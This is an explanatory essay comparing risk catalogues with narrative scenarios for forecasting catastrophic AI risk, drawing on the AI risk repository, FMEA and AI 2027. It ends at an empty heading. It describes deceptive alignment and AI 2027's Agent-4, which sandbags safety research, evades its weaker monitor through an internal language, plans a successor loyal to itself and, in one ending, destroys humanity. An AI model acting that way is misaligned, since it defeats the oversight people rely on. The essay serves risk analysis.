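# Scenarios or Lists: How Forecasters Identify the Failures That Would Dominate Catastrophic AI Risk

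## Failure modes, failure paths and why concentration matters

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help cause, harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a long power failure after a cyberattack, or a loss of human control over AI systems. Companies, governments and research groups try to forecast this risk because they have limited money and staff and must decide which dangers to work on first. *The AI risk repository* (2026), a living database, lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, but forecasters still have to work out which risks, if any, account for most of the danger.

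Forecasters can look for the failures that would dominate catastrophic AI risk by extending and sorting a list of possible failures until it has no obvious gaps. They can also trace particular chains of events, from a first failure to a disaster, and compare them. How much the choice of method matters depends on whether most of the risk comes from a few such chains or is spread thinly over many, which nobody yet knows.

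### From hazard to harm

A failure mode is a particular way in which an AI system, its users or the institutions around it can go wrong. The term comes from engineering, where analysts go through a machine part by part and ask how each part might fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to one part of an AI system, the training by which developers try to make it behave as they intend. The failure mode it describes is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. The paper gives the cause as training that rewards answers which trick human reviewers, and the effect as harmful action that nobody asked for.

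A failure path is the chain of events that leads from a failure mode to a harm. To turn the example into a path, a forecaster would have to specify what work the deceptive system was doing, what it had access to, why its overseers missed the signs and what it then damaged. Many paths can start from one failure mode. A dominant path accounts for a large share of the total risk, and the cutoff for "large" is a choice. Nuclear engineering has a near equivalent. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-significant* definition, an accident sequence qualifies when its contribution to a plant's risk exceeds a preset limit.

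A hazard is a source of danger, while a harm is the damage itself. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the hazard is the ocean. The same ocean poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies a similar division to AI. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The division is useful because most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure what models can do. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. It leaves out who would misuse the capability, against what target and past which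 defences.

Thresholds for how much harm counts as a catastrophe vary widely. California SB 53 (2025), a state law on AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, sets it at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage. Chin speaks of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise with both experts and skilled generalist forecasters, used the death of at least 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years, as one of its organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what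 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

A change of threshold can change which path dominates. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. Both count as catastrophes under California's threshold, and the cyberattack is far more likely. Under the threshold that Saeri and colleagues used, only the pandemic counts. The Californian law also requires a "single incident", which excludes damage that builds up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that such damage could be decisive, with smaller disruptions weakening institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse.

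### Risk as three questions

Most quantitative work on risk still rests on the definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. To analyse a risk, in their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, s, to which the analyst attaches a probability, p, and a measure of damage, x. The risk is then the complete set of these triplets:

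R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole distribution of damage instead of taking the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. The product is the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths and the certain loss of a million lives, but few people would regard those as the same situation. To describe the distribution, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. This produces a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A threshold for catastrophe corresponds to one point on the curve. Paté-Cornell, a specialist in engineering risk, still builds on their definition of risk in an account of quantitative risk analysis (2025).

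A catalogue (a list of risks sorted into categories, usually without the chains of events that lead to harm) answers part of the first of these questions. "Competitive dynamics" and "false information" are both entries on the list that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. Each identifies something that can go wrong but leaves out the steps by which it would kill a million people. The experts did supply probabilities and severities, so the study also covers the second and third questions, but for categories rather than paths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have pictured different causal routes to the same threshold. Chin finds the same gap across the wider literature, which has few step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their present abilities to a catastrophe.

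Overlap between categories also causes problems. Kaplan and Garrick want scenario categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls under two of them, but the categories in AI catalogues seldom are. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system which helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years without new safeguards. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, which is possible because the events can overlap. However, readers can't tell from the list what share of the total belongs to any one entry, and they would need that share to claim that one path dominates.

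No list is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by adding a category, "other", for every scenario the analysts had not thought of, and they insisted that it receive a probability like the rest. This makes the list logically complete but leaves open how to estimate that probability.

### Three things called a scenario

"Scenario" has at least three meanings in this field, and people who argue about scenarios often have different ones in mind.

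A narrative scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future. Scenario planning is the practice of testing plans against several contrasting futures, without presenting any of them as the forecast. The two scenarios in the study by Saeri and colleagues, one with business as usual and one with pragmatic safeguards, are closer to those used in scenario planning. Neither describes a sequence of events, and experts judged the same 24 risks under each.

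In engineering, as in the NRC's glossary, "accident scenario" and "accident sequence" mean the same thing. The NRC illustrates the idea with a parachute jump. The initiating event is the jump from the aeroplane. The main parachute then opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve opens or fails. The accident sequence is the route in which both fail, ending in a casualty. A "failure path" for AI is the same kind of sequence, though its branches may be harder to describe precisely.

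Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios are categories of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every kind and size. A narrative scenario with months, places and named institutions is a single member of some category, so it must be far less probable than the whole category. Showing that a particular story is very unlikely to come true as written therefore does little to show that the risk it illustrates is low. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, concedes that critics rightly object to the burdensome details in very specific stories of AI takeover. His remedy is to set out several routes to disaster, in the form "A or B or C".

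### Conjunctive and disjunctive risk

Sotala's "or" describes a disjunctive risk, meaning that any one of several paths is enough to bring it about. A risk is conjunctive if it needs several conditions all to hold. This distinction recurs throughout the debate. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the usual example of a conjunctive account, with six conditions that must all be true for the catastrophe to occur. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that the risk is disjunctive.

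For a conjunctive risk the forecaster multiplies. The product rule for two stages is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and a longer chain works the same way, with each stage conditional on all those before it. Five stages at 80% each give about 33%, so a chain of individually likely steps can still be less likely than not.

The words "given A" can make a large difference to the result. Suppose that a main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and that a reserve, tested by itself, also fails once in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives one death in a million jumps. But if the same careless person packed both, the reserve may fail on one in ten of the jumps where the main parachute fails. The risk of death is then one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Similarly, two AI monitoring systems built on the same model could fail together. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts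 to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

For a disjunctive risk the forecaster adds and then corrects for double counting. The union rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two paths at 10% each give a combined risk of 20% if they exclude each other, 19% if they are independent, and only 10% if they always occur together. For many independent paths, it is easier to multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 1. Ten independent paths at 2% each give a combined risk of about 18%, which is serious even though each path looks minor.

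Real cases mix the two. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats both pure types as simplifications and gives the example of a disaster that occurs if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. In such a structure, probabilities multiply across the stages within a path and add across alternative paths. Much of the disagreement over whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive is about how many separate paths there are and how many stages each needs.

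### Two worlds with the same total

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five mutually exclusive paths lead to the same catastrophe, with a combined probability of 10%. In an even world each path has a probability of 2%, while in a concentrated world one path has 8% and the other four have 0.5% each.

| | Even world | Concentrated world |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk at the start | 10% | 10% |
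| After halving the largest path | 9% | 6% |
| After halving one of the other paths | 9% | 9.75% |
| After cutting every path by a fifth | 8% | 8% |

A forecaster who published only the total would describe the two worlds identically, even though they call for different policies. In the even world, where the five paths tie for largest, a broad measure that cuts every path by a fifth does better than a targeted one that halves one path. In the concentrated world, the targeted measure does better, but only if it targets the largest path.

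Forecasting matters because of that proviso. Someone who halved a randomly chosen path in the concentrated world would remove four percentage points one time in five and a quarter of a point otherwise, for an average of one point. Halving any path in the even world also removes one point. Knowing which path is largest therefore lets them remove three more points on average in the concentrated world, but makes no difference in the even one. If a forecaster's list omits one path in the even world, it misses a fifth of the risk, whichever path it is. In the concentrated world, omitting a small path hardly matters, but omitting the largest misses four-fifths of the risk.

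The example simplifies by assuming that the paths are separate, but an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another. If half of the four percentage points removed from the largest path shifted to other paths, the total would fall only to 8%. Harms that worsen one another, as in the slow collapse described earlier, may be impossible to divide into separate shares.

The shares also depend on how the forecaster divides the paths. If the forecaster splits the 8% path into four variants of 2%, one for each group of attackers that might carry it out, no path in the concentrated world looks dominant any more. But if all four groups would need to steal the same AI model, a measure that halves the chance of the theft still brings the total down to 6%.

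## The case for listing every risk first

The first argument for catalogues is that if one path carries most of the danger, leaving it out is the worst mistake a forecaster can make. Nobody can estimate the probability of a risk, test an AI model for it or assign staff to it until someone has written it down. A list can also include a risk before anyone knows how it would unfold, because an entry needs only a name and a short description, while a scenario needs a mechanism.

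Cataloguers also distrust the way people choose scenarios. A team will probably start with a scenario it already worries about, and working through that scenario won't show the team what it overlooked. *The AI risk repository* offers some evidence that expert groups have narrow views. It compared 74 frameworks for classifying AI risks, and the typical framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains that the paper uses. Only 7% of the frameworks dealt with risks from many AI systems interacting. Some of this narrowness is deliberate. SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models, covers four subdomains, and nobody would expect it to cover the energy use of data centres. But even the broadest framework covered only 20 subdomains, so a reader who relied on any one of the 74 would have missed risks that another group listed.

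A shared list also lets organisations compare which risks they cover. This requires common definitions, which they often lack. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, uses the Repository's categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the Repository, sorts laws and standards by the same categories. A regulator can therefore look for a category with many reported incidents and few rules. Two scenarios by different authors are much harder to compare, since each has its own actors and sequence of events.

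### Building the Repository

According to VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, the Repository's makers wanted a checklist and found that each existing classification was useful but incomplete, so they decided to combine them. Database searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions which documents were likely to be relevant, and stopped once relevant ones no longer turned up. They read 91 in full and kept 43. The first public version, in 2024, listed 777 risks. Experts and members of the public then recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, and the total rose to 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

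The team copied out each risk in its original wording. To sort the risks, they adapted a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. When one of the team tried it on 100 risks, it had no good place for technical failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems or races between developers. The team added a seventh area and several new subcategories, tried the result on another 100 risks, revised it again and then sorted the remaining 577 risks in the early database. The current version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, and includes 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%). The others were too vague or did not describe a risk. One framework, for example, had an entry for "Governance - Regulation" with no explanation of how regulation was a danger.

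The team's search rules excluded documents about a single category of risk, along with book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. A danger described in a detailed scenario or a specialist paper is therefore missing unless a general framework also mentions it. The Repository broadly surveys what people who classify AI risks have written down, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

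### Coding a single entry

Coders label each risk by cause and by domain. The cause label records whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release.

One of the paper's examples is a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The cause is a human acting intentionally after the model's release, a combination that accounts for 18% of the risks in the database, more than any other. The example belongs in the "malicious actors and misuse" domain, under the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Fake news is also false information, which suggests the "misinformation" domain, but each risk goes in the single most relevant category, and the Repository reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently.

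The rule is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. In an early version, one subdomain covered both AI systems that pursue their own goals and the abilities that would make such systems dangerous. The team later split it in two, and a third subdomain covers cyberattacks and weapons. If an AI system with its own goals deceives its overseers and then helps build a weapon, each of the three subdomains covers part of the scenario. A coder has to choose one, and other coders might choose differently. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way.

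The number of entries under a heading is a poor guide to its importance, because it mainly reflects how often frameworks mention a subject and how finely they divide it. For example, "Competitive dynamics", the subdomain for races between companies or countries, accounts for about 1% of the risks in the database. Yet *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, lists it among the five most severe.

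### Failure mode and effects analysis

Some lists hold more information about each entry. Failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method that Touzet and colleagues applied to deceptive alignment, produces a table with one row for each way that a system can fail. In a common version, the analysts work through these steps:

1. Divide the system into parts and write down what each part is supposed to do.
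2. List the failure modes of each part.
3. Trace the effects of each failure on the rest of the system and on people, and rate their severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the causes, and rate how often the failure is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. List the existing checks and rate detectability from 1 to 10. The scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that the checks would almost certainly miss the failure.
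6. Multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.
7. Deal with the highest scores first, then rate those failures again to see whether the remedy worked.

A row of this table contains a cause, a failure and an effect, so it is already a very short failure path. The weak point is the multiplication. As an example with invented ratings, suppose a company analyses an AI assistant it offers to the public.

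| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives customers the wrong opening hours for a shop | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |
| The assistant gives an attacker usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |

The two failures tie, and a company that acted only on scores above 150 would ignore both. To see how misleading the tie is, suppose a severity of 2 means $1,000 of damage and a severity of 10 means $100 billion, while an occurrence rating of 10 means once a day and a rating of 2 means once in a thousand years. On average, the wrong opening hours would then cost about $365,000 a year and the pathogen $100 million, roughly 270 times as much.

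The scores hide this difference because the ratings are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but the ratings don't show how much worse, and multiplying them treats it as exactly five times worse. This may matter little for most factory parts, but it matters far more for catastrophic AI risk, where the worst outcome is millions of times worse than the mildest. One remedy is to review every failure with the top severity rating, whatever its score. Another is to keep the ratings separate instead of multiplying them. The UK's National Risk Register, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, plots impact on one axis and likelihood on the other, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance appear in different corners of the chart.

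The method also normally considers one failure at a time, a weakness that keeping the ratings apart does not fix. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred may get a modest score, and so may a monitoring system that is sometimes offline, but the table has no row for both failing at the same time.

### From entries to scenarios

A list can still be a good place to start writing scenarios. The pathogen row in the table becomes a failure path once a forecaster fills in the attacker, the equipment, the way past the filter and the place of release. The forecaster can fill these in many ways, and so must then decide which paths to write.

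Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest a systematic way to do this, which they developed for cyberattacks. They list the actors who might attack, the targets, and the vectors, or means of attack. They then look at how the entries combine and select the most relevant combinations. Even short lists produce many candidates. In an invented example, five kinds of actor, six kinds of target and four vectors give 120 possible scenarios.

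This procedure partly answers the worry about favourite scenarios. A team that wants to write about a hostile government attacking a power grid can see the other 119 combinations and has to consider why it is leaving them out. But the team still has to use judgement to decide which combinations are relevant. Murray and colleagues say that the chosen scenarios must represent a sufficiently large part of the risk, and a team can hardly know whether they do without some idea of how the risk is distributed. Trying to keep every scenario is also difficult. Murray and colleagues say that a rival method, which derives hazards systematically from a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, offers a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios.

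### What the European Code requires

Companies that sell AI models in the European Union now have a legal reason to go from lists to scenarios. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk". Companies may comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the obligations are law, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

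The chapter's second commitment requires a company to identify risks by two routes. The first is an open search, in which the company starts from the types of risk in an appendix and lists those that "could stem from the model and be systemic". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The company must consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which are systemic.

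The second route is a fixed list of four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company has to include these four risks even if its own search doesn't identify them. The drafters thus combined a broad catalogue, meant to catch unexpected risks, with a short list of dangers they considered too important to leave to each company's judgement.

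The company must then develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail" for every risk identified by either route. The measure contains little else and sets no minimum, so one company might write a single page about loss of control while another writes twenty detailed accounts, and each could argue that its effort was appropriate.

The third commitment covers analysis. For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, models the risk, estimates it and monitors the model after release. Chin quotes the European Commission's Code, which defines risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Under the Code, these activities may overlap, and companies may need to repeat them. A company that discovers a new pathway while testing its model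 can therefore revise its earlier work. At a minimum, companies must complete the full process before putting a model on the market.

### Six risks traced as pathways

Chin published a small-scale version of the same sequence in 2025. He began with a list of six catastrophic risks that are common in the literature and drew a flowchart for each, from hazard to harm. Leading AI companies usually test for the first three (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control). The other three arise in different ways. The table gives his outline of each risk except weapons of mass destruction.

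| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
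| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

Chin's six risks and the Code's four specified risks overlap on weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Chin omits the Code's other risk, harmful manipulation, and includes environmental and geopolitical risk, which the Code's four do not cover. The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. The Code sets duties for companies that build models, and Chin says many of his risks are outside those companies' control.

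The pathways Chin traces for the six risks vary widely in detail. The biological pathway has recognisable steps, in which someone uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen, and each step is a place to intervene. For sudden loss of control, Chin had to borrow his pathway from a work of fiction. He notes that arguments for this risk usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, without describing the physical steps. The geopolitical pathway has no particular event in the middle. The vaguer risks are not less likely for being vague, but by tracing the pathways a forecaster can see where knowledge is thin, which isn't visible from the category names alone.

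The pathways also call for different remedies. Society can guard against a biological attack by restricting the design tool or preparing for a pandemic. Restriction does little against gradual loss of control, because the hazard there is a set of useful abilities that most people want AI to have. Chin therefore proposes acting mainly later in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

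The paper follows one scenario for each of the six risks. It assigns no probabilities, does not claim to cover the main ways each risk could unfold, and does not try to show which risk matters most. A forecaster looking for a dominant path would need many more pathways, with estimates for each.

The Repository also includes Chin's paper among its 74 documents, so the two formats can be compared directly. The Repository's coders placed the paper's six risks in five subdomains. Weapons of mass destruction and cyber offence presumably share one, since a single subdomain covers both. The coding records the kinds of danger the paper discusses but has no way to record the steps in its flowcharts.

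### What a list leaves out

The main objection to catalogues concerns those missing steps. A list does not show which risks matter most or how they combine. *The AI risk repository* acknowledges that it gave up some precision for breadth and could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. These are most of what a forecaster needs to find a dominant path. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls for models that trace the causal steps from an AI system's capabilities to the resulting damage, with a probability and an impact for each step.

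Omitting interactions between risks may be a more serious flaw than omitting severity, because anyone can add a severity column to an existing list. Chin gives the example of an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. A list would put the parts of that scenario under several headings, and a reader who assessed each heading separately might never connect them. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that an ability that causes little concern by itself may be dangerous in combination with another.

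Cataloguers reply that the list was meant only as a first step, and the evidence supports them. The Repository's paper recommends follow-up research on severity and likelihood. The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs people who ask what risks exist to the Repository, and people who ask which matter most to the expert survey. The European Code requires scenarios and analysis after its list. It would be unfair to criticise a catalogue for not ranking risks when its makers never said it could.

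The reply is less convincing as a defence of starting with a list. Anyone who takes the second step has to work with the list's categories, which can distort estimates of probability, and with its gaps. The work also grows quickly, because the Repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. A team that wrote one scenario a week would need more than five years for the pairs alone. In practice it would have to choose a few combinations to write about, and the list gives it no grounds for choosing.

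## The case for writing out concrete scenarios

People who write narrative scenarios start from the present and keep asking what happens next. Each step narrows what can plausibly follow, so they don't have to pick from thousands of combinations. This process can also reveal interactions that catalogues usually leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, gives an example in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. While working at OpenAI, he wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. When he had to decide what its rivals would do, he realised that they would start calling for regulation, because rules would now slow the leader.

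Another of Kokotajlo's examples comes from a war game in which the players asked their advanced AI systems to design a reliable lie detector for humans. This made a treaty between the United States and China more feasible, because each country could test the other's leaders every day for violations. But the American president also used the device to test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says that neither of these ideas had occurred to him until he worked through events in order, though his team might have had them in some other way, and they may turn out to be wrong.

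### How the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027

The best-known scenario of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It begins in mid-2025 and goes month by month through 2027. Kokotajlo and three colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole draft and wrote another the same way. More than 100 people commented, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. Kokotajlo estimates that five people worked on it full time for more than half a year.

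The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and starts in April 2027 of the story. By then an American company has an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. The authors start there because it is the last point that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war. The AI system follows human intentions in some games and not in others. These results can't serve as probabilities, since one team designed the game, but they show how many failure paths can branch from a single starting point.

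The evidence behind the story also gets weaker as the story goes on, so the catastrophe comes in the part with the least support. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they had to estimate what happens once AI speeds up AI research, and they thought progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than they described. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

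### The failure path at the centre of the story

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI models to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow area where researchers can check the answers, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with different aims from the ones OpenBrain wrote down for it, and the path starts from this failure mode.

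OpenBrain relies on an older and weaker model, Agent-3, to watch Agent-4. Agent-4 no longer reasons in English, and Agent-3 can't follow its internal language. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. There are warning signs. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

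The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and the AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them.

This path occurs only if AI automates research, a model has the wrong aims, its overseers cannot prove it, a rival is close, and leaders decide to press on. The authors write that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people would notice bad aims far more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Forecasters can watch for whether those systems reason this way.

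Other failure paths begin in *AI 2027* and then stop. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, but the theft only speeds up the race. A cheap public model can guide amateurs in making a biological weapon, but its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them and nobody steals it. Either could have been the catastrophe in a different story, and the choice of another branch doesn't show that they are less likely. Kokotajlo does rank the dangers of superintelligence in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. He puts loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses and terrorism with weapons such as bioweapons. That ranking is his own judgement, since *AI 2027* shows how loss of control could come about but not that it should rank first.

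### Testing a policy by writing the story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the method to policy proposals and claims that many fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Some have little content. Supporters of "democratic, multinational development" of AI, for example, may have no idea what it would involve. Others rest on a poor analogy. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but an AI system that can do all knowledge work may soon be able to do the jobs that displaced workers retrain for. The aim of beating China to advanced AI raises the question of what the winner would do with its lead before China caught up.

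Liability law is an example of how the test works. Such a law would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, giving them a financial reason to be careful. In the example, the law is in force in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain must decide whether to continue with Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or stop and give up its lead to DeepCent. The law may have discouraged some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to change this pivotal decision. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 only inside the company, and if Agent-4 took over, no court would be left to award damages.

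A supporter of liability could reply that most of the danger comes from criminals or terrorists misusing AI. In that case, the courts would survive the disaster, and the prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason to prevent it. The authors agree that liability would help if this is right. They criticize people who expect a race and a misaligned AI system but recommend liability anyway. The disagreement about the law therefore depends on which failure path carries more of the risk.

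They also accept that a modest measure need not solve the whole problem. They suggest finding a story in which such a measure matters, then asking how likely the story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it. Their treatment of liability, which they call oversimplified, covers only a single moment. A law that made OpenBrain more cautious in 2026 might have left it with a safer model, or a smaller lead, by the time it had to choose.

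The second example comes from the authors' drafting of their next scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs better than the best engineers. But both countries would have been racing until then, and each would have a reason to look for ways out of the agreement. A robust pause would be much harder to reach without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The authors went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they also changed their view of what governments should do now. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms could list verification as a requirement without noticing that work on it has to begin well before the negotiations.

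The finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It recommends a path in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might already regret the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens inside the United States until the deal, but he now thinks that domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely. Writing out a scenario is supposed to expose this kind of mistake, and the team missed it in about a year of work. The mistake was at least easy to see once they had published the events in order.

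Outsiders can apply the same test. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks whether the American and Chinese governments would both sign the deal. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, so the deal would be attractive in Beijing but probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would be attractive in Washington but probably unacceptable in Beijing.

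Checking incentives can remove a real danger from a scenario if the writer cuts every irrational act as implausible, because a foolish decision may be the failure that starts the path to catastrophe. A reader who commented on the scrutiny post objected that governments often act out of ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The post allows for ignorance and failures of coordination, provided that the writer states the reason.

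The authors treat the test as a minimum standard, like asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a cost estimate before awarding a contract. A good blueprint doesn't guarantee a good building, but a firm that can't produce one is probably not ready to build.

### The costs its authors concede

A story has to pick one outcome wherever several are possible. The AI Futures Project admits that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which parts the authors are sure of. Readers may also spend their time arguing about details that hardly matter. *AI 2027*, for example, has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo says that this was only a best guess and that nobody should read much into it. The project's remedy is to add footnotes and supplements, which separate firm claims from filler for anyone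 willing to read them. It also recommends a short list of the main ideas for policymakers with little time.

Writing a detailed scenario may also make someone feel more certain while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The authors reply that abstract arguments leave people even more confused, and that outside reviewers can find the confusion that remains in a scenario. Friedman's criticism of the China deal supports the point about reviewers, although it came after publication.

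The AI Futures Project describes anchoring, or relying too heavily on one scenario, as perhaps the biggest risk. It notes that people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. Kokotajlo says the chance of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written is extremely small. The group says policies should therefore also work in many other plausible worlds, and that people should write more scenarios. It has followed its own advice to some extent with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

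So far, though, few other people have contributed scenarios. A contest for outside scenarios attracted about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most were of very low quality. Until more good ones appear, readers who compare branches will mainly be comparing one team's views.

Shorter exercises may help. At some workshops, participants each had three hours to write a scenario, then hung the scenarios on a wall in order from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. Two people whose stories match until 2028 can find the first event where they differ and argue about it. This partly answers the cataloguers' complaint that scenarios are hard to compare. The comparison works best when the stories have dates and cover the same topics, and it shows where two people disagree but not who is right.

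### Scenario planning, from Shell to AI

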